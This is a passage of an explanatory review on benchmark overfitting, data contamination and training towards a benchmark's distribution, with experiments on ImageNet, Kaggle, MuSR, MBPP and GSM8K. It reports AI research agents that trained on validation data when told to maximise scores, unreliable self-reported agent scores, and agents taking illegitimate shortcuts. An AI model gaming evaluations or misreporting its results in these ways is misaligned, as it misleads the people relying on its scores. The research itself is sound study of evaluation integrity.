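| | Original test | New test | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 |
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |
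| ImageNet, best model | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |

The pattern across models suggests that years of overfitting did not cause these drops. Later models had more opportunity to adapt to the old test items, so overfitting should have made their drops larger. Instead, models that scored higher on the original test had smaller drops. Each extra point on that test went with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test, and the ranking of the models hardly changed.

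The slope is as high as 1.7 partly because models that score close to 100% on one test have little room to drop on another, so the line has to steepen near the top. Recht and colleagues also plotted their results on a probit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. On that scale, the models in the table give a slope close to 1 for both benchmarks. That is still no sign of diminishing returns, and the models rank the same on any scale.

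They could not exclude a form of overfitting that lowers every model's score by about the same number of points. They wrote that testing for it would probably require new items drawn in exactly the same way as the old ones. Most of Kaggle's private test sets meet this condition, and Roelofs and colleagues found no uniform drop in scores on them.

### Harder images or a biased measurement?

Recht and colleagues thought their new images were slightly harder. They measured each image's "selection frequency", the share of Mechanical Turk workers who picked it as an example of its category. They then built three versions of the new ImageNet test, all with correct labels. Scores fell by an average of 11.8 points on the version that most closely matched the original's selection frequency. They fell by 3.2 points on a version in which at least 70% of workers had picked each image, and rose by 2.1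 points on one made of the most frequently picked images. The choice of version moved scores by about 14 points, as much as the gap between the best and worst post-AlexNet neural networks they tested.

The 11.8-point drop was still puzzling, because the version that produced it was supposed to match the original. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to the matching. About ten workers had judged each image, so each selection frequency was a noisy estimate. Engstrom and colleagues explain the consequence with coins. If you flip each coin in a pile of fair coins ten times, about one in a thousand will land heads every time. Those coins will have the same record as two-headed coins, but on the next ten flips they will land heads only about half the time.

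The Flickr pool contained many unclear images. If 75% of workers picked an image from that pool, it was more likely to be a worse image that had scored well by chance. An original ImageNet image with the same measured frequency had already passed a quality filter, so its true frequency was probably higher. Matching images on measured frequency therefore made the new test harder than intended.

Engstrom and colleagues had 40 new workers judge each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the replacements, although the earlier measurements had been slightly higher for the replacements. After correcting for the bias, they estimated that only 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained, plus or minus 1.5. Adaptive overfitting can therefore explain little of the drop, since the unexplained part also includes the effects of any other differences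 between the two sets.

### Why so little?

The worst-case theorems allow far more overfitting than this, so researchers have looked for features of ordinary practice that prevent it. Recht and colleagues mention that the field may in effect be using the Ladder, because researchers mostly build on results that beat the record.

Another explanation is that the models are alike. If two models make the same mistakes, luck raises or lowers their scores together, so testing the second adds little risk of overfitting. The union bound doesn't account for this. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent.

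Mania and colleagues then calculated how many models, chosen in advance, could all be scored to within 1 point with 95% confidence on a test of 50,000 images. The ordinary union bound guarantees about 257,000, and allowing for the models' similarity raises this roughly fourfold. If one also assumes that some images are easy for every model and that mistakes on the rest are independent, the number reaches 100 million. The real models did not quite fit that assumption, since 4.7% of the images were misclassified by all 66 of them, but Mania and colleagues expect this to make the true number higher still. The number needs to be large because a developer who adapts to scores could build many different models next, depending on those scores, and the guarantee has to cover them all. Models from an automated search for network designs on CIFAR-10 were even more alike, agreeing on about 97.5% of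 images.

Having more possible answers also limits overfitting, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* proves an upper limit on score inflation that falls as the number of classes grows, and *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019) later determined how much inflation is possible. Having many classes protects less against someone who starts from a good model, as in the router attack.

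The worst-case theorems hold even for an analyst who makes perfect use of every past score. *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Zrnic and Hardt, 2019) gives guarantees for "natural" analysts, whose use of earlier results is limited, for example because recent results influence them more than old ones. The guarantees range from the optimistic bound for models fixed in advance to the pessimistic bound for an adversary, depending on how strict the limits are.

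These explanations could all be true, and the Kaggle and ImageNet results do little to show which matters most. But each explanation suggests that an optimiser that remembers every score and has no habits of its own might overfit more than people do.

### Automated search

Developers often use software to choose a model's settings, or *hyperparameters*. Random search picks settings without using earlier scores. *Bayesian optimisation* fits a statistical model to earlier scores and uses it to propose the next settings, so it adapts to the validation set, the held-out items that guide development. *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn, 2025) compared the two methods on 64 datasets, with 100 runs of each method per dataset and 250 proposals per run. Every proposal received a score on both a validation set of at most 500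 items and a separate test set.

When a search keeps the best of 250 scores, that score is partly luck. To separate this from adaptive overfitting, Schröder and colleagues averaged the gap between validation and test performance over all the proposals made at each step, not just the best ones. Under random search, this average should stay near zero. Under Bayesian optimisation, it rose with the number of steps on 41 of 48 classification datasets, even after a strict correction for multiple testing. The effect appeared on 25 of the 29 datasets with two classes and 16 of the 19 with more, but was significantly weaker on those with more than two, as the theory about multiple classes predicts. It appeared on only 3 of 16 regression datasets.

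The effect was small in absolute terms. On Adult, a two-class dataset that was the researchers' main example, the search's last proposals were overfitted by about 0.8 points. The settings it finally selected were overfitted by 2.2 points, because selection also favors settings that scored well partly by luck. Across all the two-class datasets, the selected settings were overfitted by 3.3 points on average, with a median of 2.3.

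These results are consistent with the Kaggle study. Schröder and colleagues used validation sets far smaller than the 10,000 items that Roelofs and colleagues recommend, and their 100 repetitions let them detect effects too small to see in a single competition. They also found that larger validation sets do not entirely remove the problem. With 100 validation items on Adult, the winners from Bayesian optimisation were overfitted 1.1 times as much as those from random search. With 5,000 items, both were overfitted much less, but the ratio was 3.3. Even so, Bayesian optimisation found better models than random search.

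### AI research agents

An AI research agent is a language model that plans machine learning experiments, writes the code and runs it. It could query a validation set continuously. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) gave agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus eight tasks, including image classification and language modelling. The agents made up to several hundred attempts per task, and after each attempt they saw a validation score but not the validation items. On all eight tasks, validation performance stayed close to performance on another hidden set.

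The researchers' explanation is that successful strategies are simple. They had another agent compress each winning strategy into a prompt of at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words). A fresh agent, given the prompt and the training data but not the validation set, came within 5% of the original performance or beat it in 38 of 41 cases. A prompt that short cannot carry much information about individual validation items. The agents did just as well when the only feedback was whether each attempt had beaten the record.

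Bertran and colleagues then tried to make the agents overfit. They gave them the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs. On several tasks, the researchers also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels. For 38 of the 102 recorded improvements, the validation result was more than 10% better than the hidden one. The agents had often trained on the validation items, so this is contamination rather than adaptive overfitting. The gains disappeared when fresh agents worked from short descriptions of the strategies.

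Scores can also be unreliable when agents do their own scoring. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 30 Kaggle competitions from the MLE-bench benchmark. Earlier work on the benchmark had found that choosing each final submission by its test score instead of its validation score would raise the share of runs winning a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. Researchers had attributed this to overfitting. Hambardzumyan and colleagues suspected noise, because the agents had been choosing their own validation splits and reporting their own results. An agent could record a high score because of a lucky split or a bug in its scoring code, and the search would then build on that result.

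To find out, they fixed one validation split for the whole search, hid its labels and moved the scoring outside the agents' control. With self-reported scores, the agents on average outperformed about 57% of the human leaderboard after 24 hours and 56% after 72. With the fixed split, the agents outperformed 72% after 24 hours and 76% after 72. Choosing the final submission on items the search had never used made little difference, though it should have helped noticeably if the agents had been overfitting the fixed split.

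A gap between validation and test scores can have causes other than overfitting. *FML-bench* (2026), a comparison of research agents, notes that a positive gap indicates overfitting and a negative gap indicates a harder test split, but its main results give only the gap's absolute size, which doesn't distinguish between the two.

None of these experiments shows what agents would do with far more queries than people make. Bertran and colleagues' study had several hundred attempts per task, far fewer than the 24,532 submissions to the Allstate competition. Hambardzumyan and colleagues warn that true overfitting may become a problem as agents get more computing power.

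## Why can a model trained towards a benchmark pass every holdout check?

The checks described so far compare a model's results on one set of test items with its results on other items from the same source. The source is exactly the same for Kaggle's public and private splits, and approximately the same for the rebuilt versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. These comparisons can reveal a sampling gap, but training on imitations of the test items can raise a model's score substantially without creating a sampling gap.

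### A generator that imitates the test

Suppose a benchmark consists of 10,000 arithmetic word problems, and a developer who wants a high score never opens the test file.

1. The developer reads the benchmark's published description and a few sample problems that are not in the test, then instructs a strong language model to write more problems like them. This model is the generator.
2. The generator writes 100,000 problems with solutions, and the developer trains a new model on them.
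3. The developer runs the new model on the test once. The model depends on the generator, and the generator depends on the description and the samples. Neither depends on which 10,000 problems the benchmark's makers happened to draw.
4. Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies. With 95% confidence, the score is within 1.4 points of the model's accuracy on the test distribution.
5. A customer sees the score and concludes that the model will do about as well on the target tasks.

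The reasoning is sound through step 4, but no theorem supports step 5. Step 4 requires only that the model does not depend on the particular sample of items. The model may still depend on the distribution in any way, and developers normally get a model to do well on a distribution by training it on examples from that distribution. The analysts in the hardness proofs knew the distribution completely, but they still had to work out which items were in the sample before they could overfit to it.

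A developer who tests many versions of the generator could overfit to the test items, and Thresholdout or the Ladder would limit this. Neither method would limit the gain from making the generator imitate the benchmark more closely, because the model would improve across the whole test distribution, including on a private split.

Searching the training data for test items doesn't help either. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks for AI agents with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, using exact text matching, a search for near-duplicates and an assessment of whether two tasks meant the same thing. Such a search can find a training task that copies or rewords a test item. It would correctly pass a task that is only the same kind of problem, since that isn't contamination.

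Kaggle competitors routinely target the test distribution. They get a training set, usually from the same source as the test set, and try to do as well as possible on that source. Public and private accuracy should nearly match whether competitors target the test distribution completely or not at all, so a small gap is no evidence about how much targeting took place. Roelofs and colleagues found that the two nearly matched in most of the competitions they studied. Their study left out performance drops caused by distribution shift because measuring those would take a different experimental setup.

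Training towards a benchmark does little harm in a competition when the organiser cares about the population that supplied the data. An insurer that wants to predict its customers' purchases can test models on its own customers, so the test data nearly matches the task. But few people who consult a GSM8K score want GSM8K problems solved. They also know less about how the model was trained. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes this as a break with the ImageNet era.

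Step 5 needs further assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka name two: that the benchmark adequately represents the wider task, and that the result would hold up on other reasonable tests of that task. Each needs its own evidence.

### A hundred skills

Suppose the target tasks call equally on 100 skills, the benchmark tests 10 of them, and a model starts at 60% on every skill. Its benchmark score and its accuracy on the target tasks are both 60%. The developer then trains it on imitations of the benchmark, and its accuracy on the 10 tested skills rises to 90%. If the other 90 skills stay at 60%, target accuracy is

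(10 × 90 + 90 × 60) / 100 = 63%

The benchmark score has risen by 30 points and target accuracy by 3. Dividing the accuracy gain by the benchmark gain gives a *transfer ratio* of 0.1. In practice, researchers usually have to measure the accuracy gain on a control benchmark. The table shows how the ratio changes if the training also affects the untested skills.

| Change in the 90 untested skills | Benchmark score | Private split | Target accuracy | Transfer ratio |
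|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 90 | 63 | 0.1 |
| 15 points up | 90 | 90 | 76.5 | 0.55 |
| 5 points down | 90 | 90 | 58.5 | −0.05 |

The benchmark and the private split give the same results in every row, so they can't show which row describes the model. In the last row, the model's score rises by 30 points even though the model gets worse at the target tasks. With that rise, the model gets worse overall whenever its performance on the untested skills falls by more than about 3.3 points.

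In general, if the benchmark tests a share *p* of the skills, and the untested skills gain *r* times as much as the tested ones, then

transfer ratio = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *r*

The ratio is therefore close to *r* for a benchmark that covers a small part of the target tasks. Real skills overlap, so practice at word problems may well help with other arithmetic. How much it helps has to be measured by experiment, and the results vary between benchmarks.

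### A bound on the transfer gap

A branch of machine learning theory called domain adaptation studies models that learn from one distribution and work on another. Hoeffding's inequality does not hold between two distributions, as *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) points out, so the usual guarantee is unavailable. The best-known replacement comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They call the two distributions the source and the target. In our case the source is the test distribution, which the developer's training data imitates, and the target is the distribution of target tasks. Leaving out a term for estimation from finite samples, their bound is

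target error ≤ source error + ½*d* + λ

The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single model in the class under consideration could achieve, so it is small if one model could do well on both distributions. The middle term, ½*d*, measures how different the distributions are. Any two models in the class disagree at some rate on the source and at some rate on the target, and ½*d* is the largest difference between these two rates over all pairs of models.

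The proof compares the trained model with the best joint model.

1. On the target, the trained model's error is at most the joint model's error plus the rate at which the two disagree.
2. By the definition of *d*, they disagree on the target at most ½*d* more often than on the source.
3. On the source, their rate of disagreement is at most the sum of their errors.

Adding these up gives the bound. Ben-David and colleagues prove it for yes-or-no classification, but the same three steps work for any problem with a single right answer.

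In the hundred-skill example, the source error after training is 0.1. A large language model is flexible enough that two versions of it could agree on all 10 tested skills and disagree on everything else. They would then disagree on none of the source and 90% of the target, so ½*d* is 0.9. The bound on the target error is 0.1 + 0.9 + λ, which is at least 1, so it rules nothing out because no error rate can exceed 1. Calculating the worst case directly gives little more assurance, since a model that failed at every untested skill would still score 90% on the benchmark, with a target accuracy of 9%.

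Before the training, the bound was 0.4 + 0.9 + λ. Training towards the benchmark lowered the first term but not the other two, because they depend on the distributions and the class of models. The bound would usefully limit the error if it fell well below 1, but that would require a benchmark much closer to the target tasks.

Ben-David and colleagues also show how to estimate this kind of divergence without marking any answers, by training a classifier to tell source problems from target problems. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that if the classifier does this easily, the divergence is large and the bound is loose. The model may still transfer well, but the theory doesn't guarantee it.

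A better bound would not remove the difficulty, because two sets of target tasks can agree on the source data and still require different answers elsewhere. A learner that sees only the source data cannot tell which set it will face, so, as *From Approximation to Emergence* notes, it cannot guarantee low error on both.

### Why a correlation can break

In practice, accuracy on one distribution often predicts accuracy on another much better than these bounds suggest. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and compared each model's accuracy on its training distribution with its accuracy on a second one. On a probit scale, the results often lay close to a straight line. The line explained 99.7% of the variance for 1,060 models tested on CIFAR-10 and a later reproduction of it, and 98.4% for 162 models tested on satellite images from different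 periods. Changing a model's settings, its training time or the amount of training data moved it along the line.

One exception was detecting tumours in tissue samples, where models with 95% accuracy on samples from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on samples from a new hospital.

A customer could predict a model's accuracy on the target tasks from its benchmark score if the two followed a tight linear relationship across models. Miller and colleagues found such lines in their main experiments, where every model in a comparison had trained on data from the same distribution. Distribution targeting changes the training data, and when Miller and colleagues changed it too, some models left the line. Models trained on ImageNet, with no CIFAR-10 training, lost less accuracy between the original CIFAR-10 test and its reproduction than CIFAR-10 models did. Once fine-tuned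 on CIFAR-10, such models returned to the original line. Miller and colleagues take this as support for the idea that part of the usual drop comes from training on the original test's distribution, which favours patterns that work better there than elsewhere. If language models behave the same way, a targeted model will tend to do worse on other tasks than an untargeted model with the same benchmark score.

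They also offer a simple mathematical model of the lines, in which extra training data can lift a classifier above the line if the data contains information about how the second distribution differs from the first. Varied web text may contain such information about the target tasks, but imitations of the benchmark don't necessarily contain it.

A correlation that fails when people start to act on it is an example of *Goodhart's law*. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies the law to benchmarks and attributes to Strathern the more familiar version, that a measure is no longer a good measure once it becomes a target.

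*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates several mechanisms behind the law. One is selection, in which whoever picks the highest score also picks the luck in it. Distribution targeting works through intervention instead. In one of the paper's examples, pupils' scores on two tests are correlated, and a teacher then trains general test-taking skills. The correlation will probably fall, because the teacher has changed one of the causes of doing well on both tests. In another variant, someone with an incentive to raise a measure finds a factor that affects the measure but used to be constant, and begins to vary that factor.

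Practice on benchmark-like problems can raise a model's benchmark score without raising its target accuracy. Suppose target accuracy depends only on general ability, which has a standard deviation of 10 points across models, and the benchmark score is general ability plus the effect of practice. If no models get this practice, or all get the same amount, the score and target accuracy are perfectly correlated. If the effect of practice varies independently of ability, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the correlation falls to 0.71, and at 20 points it falls to 0.45, even though the models' general abilities are unchanged.

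Goodhart's law is a tendency, so optimising a measure can still be worthwhile. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation doesn't advance the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) also describes a benign case, in which extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme discrepancies, so a very high score still usually indicates a very good model.

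### Would other test items have changed the training data?

Contamination and distribution targeting can look alike, since both may fill the training data with problems much like those on the test. They differ in whether the training data depends on the particular items in the test. If the benchmark's makers had drawn different items from the same test distribution, and everyone had otherwise behaved in the same way, contaminated training data would have been different, but data that only targeted the distribution would have been the same.

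If training would have been different had the makers drawn other test items, the model depends on those items and the simple holdout guarantee no longer applies. Otherwise, the model is independent of them, and any systematic overstatement is part of the transfer gap. The generator in the five steps above would have written the same problems whichever items the makers had drawn, so its output is targeting.

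Developers often delete generated training problems that match test items. This makes the training data depend on the test, since different test items would have led to different deletions. But it can hardly inflate the score, because it removes practice on problems that are on the test.

**Paraphrased test items** are contamination even though the wording has changed, because different test items would have produced different paraphrases. The new wording does make them harder to detect. When Spiesberger and colleagues tried published filtering methods on the semantic duplicates they had found, no single method removed more than 6.5% of them.

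Developers can give a generator the practice problems that many benchmarks publish and use them as examples for producing training data. If the scored items are separate, choosing different ones would not have changed the generator's output, so this is targeting. A score on the practice problems themselves would be contaminated. Spiesberger and colleagues ran a similar experiment on MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. They trained a model on synthetic duplicates of half the items, and its accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, so comparing the halves would have shown no sampling gap.

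This verdict depends on a clean split. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which tests whether AI agents take illegitimate shortcuts in machine learning tasks, lists several ways test information reaches a model. One is through samples from a common source that end up on both sides of a split. If a reading benchmark puts questions about the same passage in both its development set and its test set, a generator seeded with the development set can reveal something about the test set.

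Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report that the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their training data mixtures through extensive trials on benchmarks. If they scored those trials on the test items themselves, different items could have led to a different mixture and so a different model. This is adaptive overfitting, but a single choice can cause only a little of it. With 10,000 test items, the union bound gives a margin of 1.9 points for 50 candidate models, compared with 1.4 for a single model. A larger gain than that must mostly be a real improvement on the test distribution, though it may not extend to the target tasks. Repeated rounds of selection would weaken this guarantee.

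Training data can contain duplicates of test items that were written independently of the benchmark. For example, one MBPP task asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and Spiesberger and colleagues found the same function in Olmo's training data. Programmers have many reasons to write such a function without having seen MBPP. If this one was written that way, it would have been in the training data even if MBPP had used different test items. Spiesberger and colleagues still count it as soft contamination, because they define a duplicate by whether learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. Such an independent duplicate does not bias the score as an estimate of accuracy on the test distribution, since fresh MBPP tasks would probably have duplicates in the training data about as often. But the score may overstate how well the model handles programming tasks that few people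 have written up.

It is often hard to tell whether a duplicate was written independently or copied from the benchmark. Spiesberger and colleagues found duplicates more often for the easier problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. This could happen because many people write the same simple programs independently, or because people copy easy problems more often than hard ones.

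## How far does near-benchmark training raise scores, and does the gain transfer?

Theory does not determine how much near-distribution data raises a benchmark score or how much of the gain transfers to other tasks, so researchers measure both by experiment. They train a model on problems that resemble a benchmark's items, then test it on items it has not seen and on a control benchmark. In these experiments, the benchmark score has risen by as much as 22 points. The transfer ratio, the gain on the control benchmark divided by the gain on the target benchmark, has ranged from about zero to well above one.

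### What Olmo 3's training data already contains

A developer can train on near-distribution data without intending to. Spiesberger and colleagues looked for semantic duplicates of benchmark items in the training data of Olmo 3, one of the few capable models whose data is public. They converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They searched all of the roughly 2.4 million post-training examples and a 1% sample of the much larger pretraining text. A language model then judged whether the closest matches to each benchmark item were the same task.

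The researchers found duplicates for every test item in MBPP and for 76% of the test items from CodeForces. The CodeForces figure is probably too low, because the search skipped 99% of the pretraining text and the judge missed real duplicates more often than it accepted false ones. On CodeForces problems the researchers had labelled themselves, the judge missed 30% of the cases where the test item was a special case of the training problem, and wrongly accepted 4% of the cases where the training problem covered only part of the test item.

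The 76% includes questions for which Olmo's data contained only a related problem. Only 15% of the CodeForces duplicates were near-verbatim copies, and 63% were different problems that the same algorithm solves. For MBPP, the shares were 2% and 43%. One MBPP task, for example, asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. If you count each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1, the task becomes finding the stretch with the largest sum, a textbook exercise that appears in Olmo's data. It is debatable whether such a pair should count as a duplicate, and a stricter definition would give a lower figure.

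Developers' usual filters miss such duplicates because they look for matching text. Spiesberger and colleagues surveyed nine model releases, from GPT-3 to Claude Opus 4.5, and found that most of the developers searched for shared runs of 10 to 20 words. Only the report on Gemini 2.5 mentions a filter based on meaning, and it gives no details.

### Training on half a benchmark

To measure how such data affects a score, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies or rewritten versions of half of a benchmark's items and tested it on both halves. Relative to the unseen half, the training data is only other problems of the same kind, which is what a developer targeting the distribution would generate. The gain on the unseen half therefore estimates the gain on the test distribution without memorised answers.

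They used three benchmarks, each with a control.

- **MuSR** has 250 murder mysteries, each built from a tree of facts about two suspects. The rewritten versions tell a new story from the same facts, or change facts that don't affect the answer. The control is True Detective, another set of mysteries.
- **ZebraLogic** has 1,000 logic puzzles in which the solver fills in a grid from clues. The researchers reworded the puzzles, shuffled the clues or replaced categories, for example colours with shapes. The control is ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.
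- **MBPP** has short Python tasks. The researchers reworded the tasks and had Claude Opus 4.5 write new solutions, which they checked by running the tests. The control is HumanEval.

The table shows the changes in percentage points, with the transfer ratio calculated from the unseen half. It omits the ratio where the unseen half gained less than one standard error, because dividing by a number so close to zero gives a meaningless result.

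| Training data | Seen half | Unseen half | Control | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | +21.9 | +21.3 | −0.6 | −0.03 |
| MuSR, new stories from the same facts | +19.8 | +20.2 | +1.0 | 0.05 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | +11.5 | +6.5 | −0.6 | −0.09 |
| ZebraLogic, reworded | +2.3 | −0.7 | −0.8 | – |
| MBPP, exact copies | +16.6 | +2.4 | −6.1 | – |
| MBPP, reworded with new solutions | +8.7 | +7.2 | +11.7 | 1.6 |

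On MuSR, Olmo improved about equally on both halves, so it seems to have learned a method for solving this kind of mystery. Further runs support this, because the gain depended on which model wrote the worked reasoning in the training examples, and Olmo came close to that model's own score. It reached 86% to 87% with reasoning by Claude Opus 4.5, which scores about 92% on MuSR, and about 82% with reasoning by the weaker GPT-4.1 mini, which scores 84%.

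What Olmo learned did not help it on True Detective. It did no harm elsewhere either, since accuracy on six other tests of science, reading and common sense changed by less than 1.5 points. This matches the case in the hundred-skill example where the untested skills do not change.

The results on MBPP were almost the opposite. Training on exact copies of test items raised scores mainly on those items, which is ordinary contamination and would show up as a sampling gap. Training on rewritten items raised scores on both halves of MBPP by similar amounts, and raised HumanEval scores by even more.

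### How far to trust these ratios

The ratio of 0.05 for MuSR has a wide margin of error. Spiesberger and colleagues give a standard error of 3.3 points for each True Detective score, so the 1-point change has a 95% interval of about −8 to +10 points. Dividing that interval by the 20-point gain on MuSR gives a ratio between −0.4 and 0.5, which rules out full transfer but not a transfer of one third.

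True Detective was also a poor control for Olmo 3, which scores about 28% on it, close to chance. A model that guesses on nearly every mystery could become noticeably better at reasoning about suspects and still solve none of them. The researchers acknowledge this, call their unchanged control scores only weak evidence against transfer, and recommend controls on which the model scores well above chance.

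The ratio of 1.6 for MBPP is even less certain because both of its parts are noisy. The gain of 7.2 points on the unseen half has a standard error of about 4.8, and if the true gain were one standard error higher, the ratio would be about 1. HumanEval is also very similar to MBPP, since both involve writing short Python functions from a description, so a high ratio here is weak evidence of transfer to larger programming jobs. The model may also have learned something from the rewritten solutions that it did not learn from the originals, because the researchers had asked for an explanatory comment above every line. That would explain why training on exact copies of the same tasks did not raise the HumanEval score.

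Earlier contamination complicates the results on two of the three benchmarks. Olmo 3 had already trained on duplicates of every MBPP test item, which may have left less to gain. Its reinforcement learning data contained exact copies of about half of the ZebraLogic puzzles, so many of the "unseen" puzzles were not new to it. The model could have made the 6.5-point gain on that half by recovering something it had learned before.

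The ZebraLogic results also show that near-distribution data does not always raise scores. Rewording the puzzles or shuffling their clues produced almost no gain. Applying all three changes at once lowered accuracy by more than 8 points on both halves. Spiesberger and colleagues tentatively suggest that the combined changes moved the training puzzles and their worked reasoning too far from the test.

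Training on texts that were merely similar to the benchmark items didn't help either. The fine-tuning data were the items in Olmo's training data whose embeddings were closest to the benchmark's, excluding true duplicates. Accuracy on MuSR and MBPP changed by less than 3 points, and accuracy on ZebraLogic fell from 37% to 23%. It seems that training problems raise a score only if they are solved the same way as the test problems, and that a shared topic is not enough.

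### At realistic rates

Training only on rewritten test items is an extreme case, so Spiesberger and colleagues estimated how common duplicates are in practice. Of the 0.1% of Olmo's training texts that were closest to a given MBPP item, about 40% were true duplicates, or roughly 4 in every 10,000 training texts overall. They reproduced this rate for MuSR, which has no natural duplicates in Olmo's post-training data.

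They fine-tuned three base models on 10,000 ordinary examples. In a second version, they replaced 500 of these with rewritten MuSR stories, four for each of 125 seen items. In a third, they used four exact copies of each seen item instead. The table gives the results after ten passes through the data. The last three columns show accuracy on the seen half minus accuracy on the unseen half, the gap that a comparison with a private split would reveal.

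| | Unseen, clean | Unseen, rewritten | Unseen, exact | Gap, clean | Gap, rewritten | Gap, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 | 1.5 | 7.0 | 24.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 33.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 | −1.0 | 2.9 | 25.0 |

Training on rewritten stories raised accuracy on unseen items by 10 to 11 points in all three models, and each difference was statistically significant. A private split would easily reveal training on exact copies, which produced gaps of 24 points or more between the two halves. For rewritten stories the gap would be 3 to 7 points, which is hard to tell from noise with 125 items in each half. The split also would not reveal the gain of 10 to 11 points, because it appears in both halves.

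The Olmo result is the least reliable. Each story has two suspects, so guessing gives 50%, and the clean model ended at 51%. Halfway through training it had scored 57%, slightly more than the model trained with rewritten stories had then. So part of the final 11-point difference comes from the clean model getting worse. The two Qwen models already showed a clear benefit at the halfway stage.

The "realistic" rate of 4 in 10,000 comes from MBPP, whose simple functions are very common, and few benchmarks will have as many accidental duplicates. The researchers duplicated each of the 125 seen items at this rate, so rewritten stories made up 5% of the training data. Accidental contamination may seldom reach that level for a single benchmark, but a developer who generates problems on purpose can choose any level.

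The evidence on transfer is thin here too. Olmo's accuracy on True Detective stayed flat, again near chance, but Qwen3-8B's rose modestly, so Qwen3-8B may have learned something about mysteries in general.

### Imitating GSM8K

Thankaraj and colleagues studied distribution targeting directly. They trained models of several sizes on synthetic imitations of a benchmark and compared the effect with that of training on the test set itself. Their measure, the *Inflation Score*, uses a held-out set matched to the benchmark in the capability it tests, which plays the part of a control benchmark. It records how much the extra data increases the gap between benchmark and held-out accuracy, compared with a model trained without that data. As a plain difference, this is

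inflation = (benchmark − held-out accuracy, with the extra data) − (benchmark − held-out accuracy, without it)

Rearranging the terms connects it to the transfer ratio:

inflation = benchmark gain − held-out gain = benchmark gain × (1 − transfer ratio)

Inflation is zero if the whole gain transfers and equals the gain if none of it does. By this formula, inflation in the runs above is about 19 points for rewritten MuSR stories and −4.5 points for rewritten MBPP tasks, though the runs had imperfect controls. Inflation measures how many points fail to transfer, while the transfer ratio measures the share of the gain that does. A gain that does not transfer has a ratio of zero whether it is 2 points or 20, but the 2-point gain misleads readers much less.

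If the difference in difficulty between the benchmark and the held-out set is the same for both models, it appears in both brackets and cancels.

Thankaraj and colleagues found that synthetic data close to a benchmark can inflate its score as much as training on the test set. But in the MuSR runs at realistic rates, exact copies raised scores on the copied items far more than rewritten versions did. These results need not conflict, because the MuSR experiment used 500 examples of each kind, while a developer can generate many more imitations than a benchmark has items.

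Factory-GSM is a rewritten GSM8K that keeps the structure of each solution but changes the surface context. In an invented example, a problem about sharing apples among children might become one about dividing parts among machines, with the same number of steps and operations. Someone who has learned to do the arithmetic should do about as well on either version. The models trained on imitations of GSM8K did substantially worse on Factory-GSM, which suggests that they had learned shortcuts specific to the benchmark.

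This is consistent with the MuSR result, though the two may seem to conflict. Olmo did well on new stories about new crimes, but the same procedure had generated both the training and test stories. Factory-GSM keeps the logic but removes the familiar style. Replacing colours with shapes in the ZebraLogic training data was a similar change, and the benefit disappeared there too.

Filters based on embeddings have trouble detecting this kind of data because they measure what a text is about. Thankaraj and colleagues found that comparing gradients detected the specialisation better, though still imperfectly. A training example's gradient is the direction in which it would push the model's internal numbers, so examples with similar gradients change the model in similar ways, even if their wording differs. The researchers also audited 46 models with publicly available weights and saw similar patterns.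 This is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, because an auditor does not decide what goes into the training data.

Current coding agents also score lower when familiar tasks are changed. MaxxBench takes 89 tasks from the programming benchmark DeepSWE and alters their requirements or starting code, with matching changes to the tests. When *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Unlike the Inflation Score, these figures have no untargeted model as a baseline, so some of the drop could be because the altered tasks are harder. The drop also does not distinguish imitation from leakage. On another benchmark, Kimi-K3.1-Pro stated grading rules that were in the hidden tests but not in its instructions, which suggests contamination.

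### When gains do carry over

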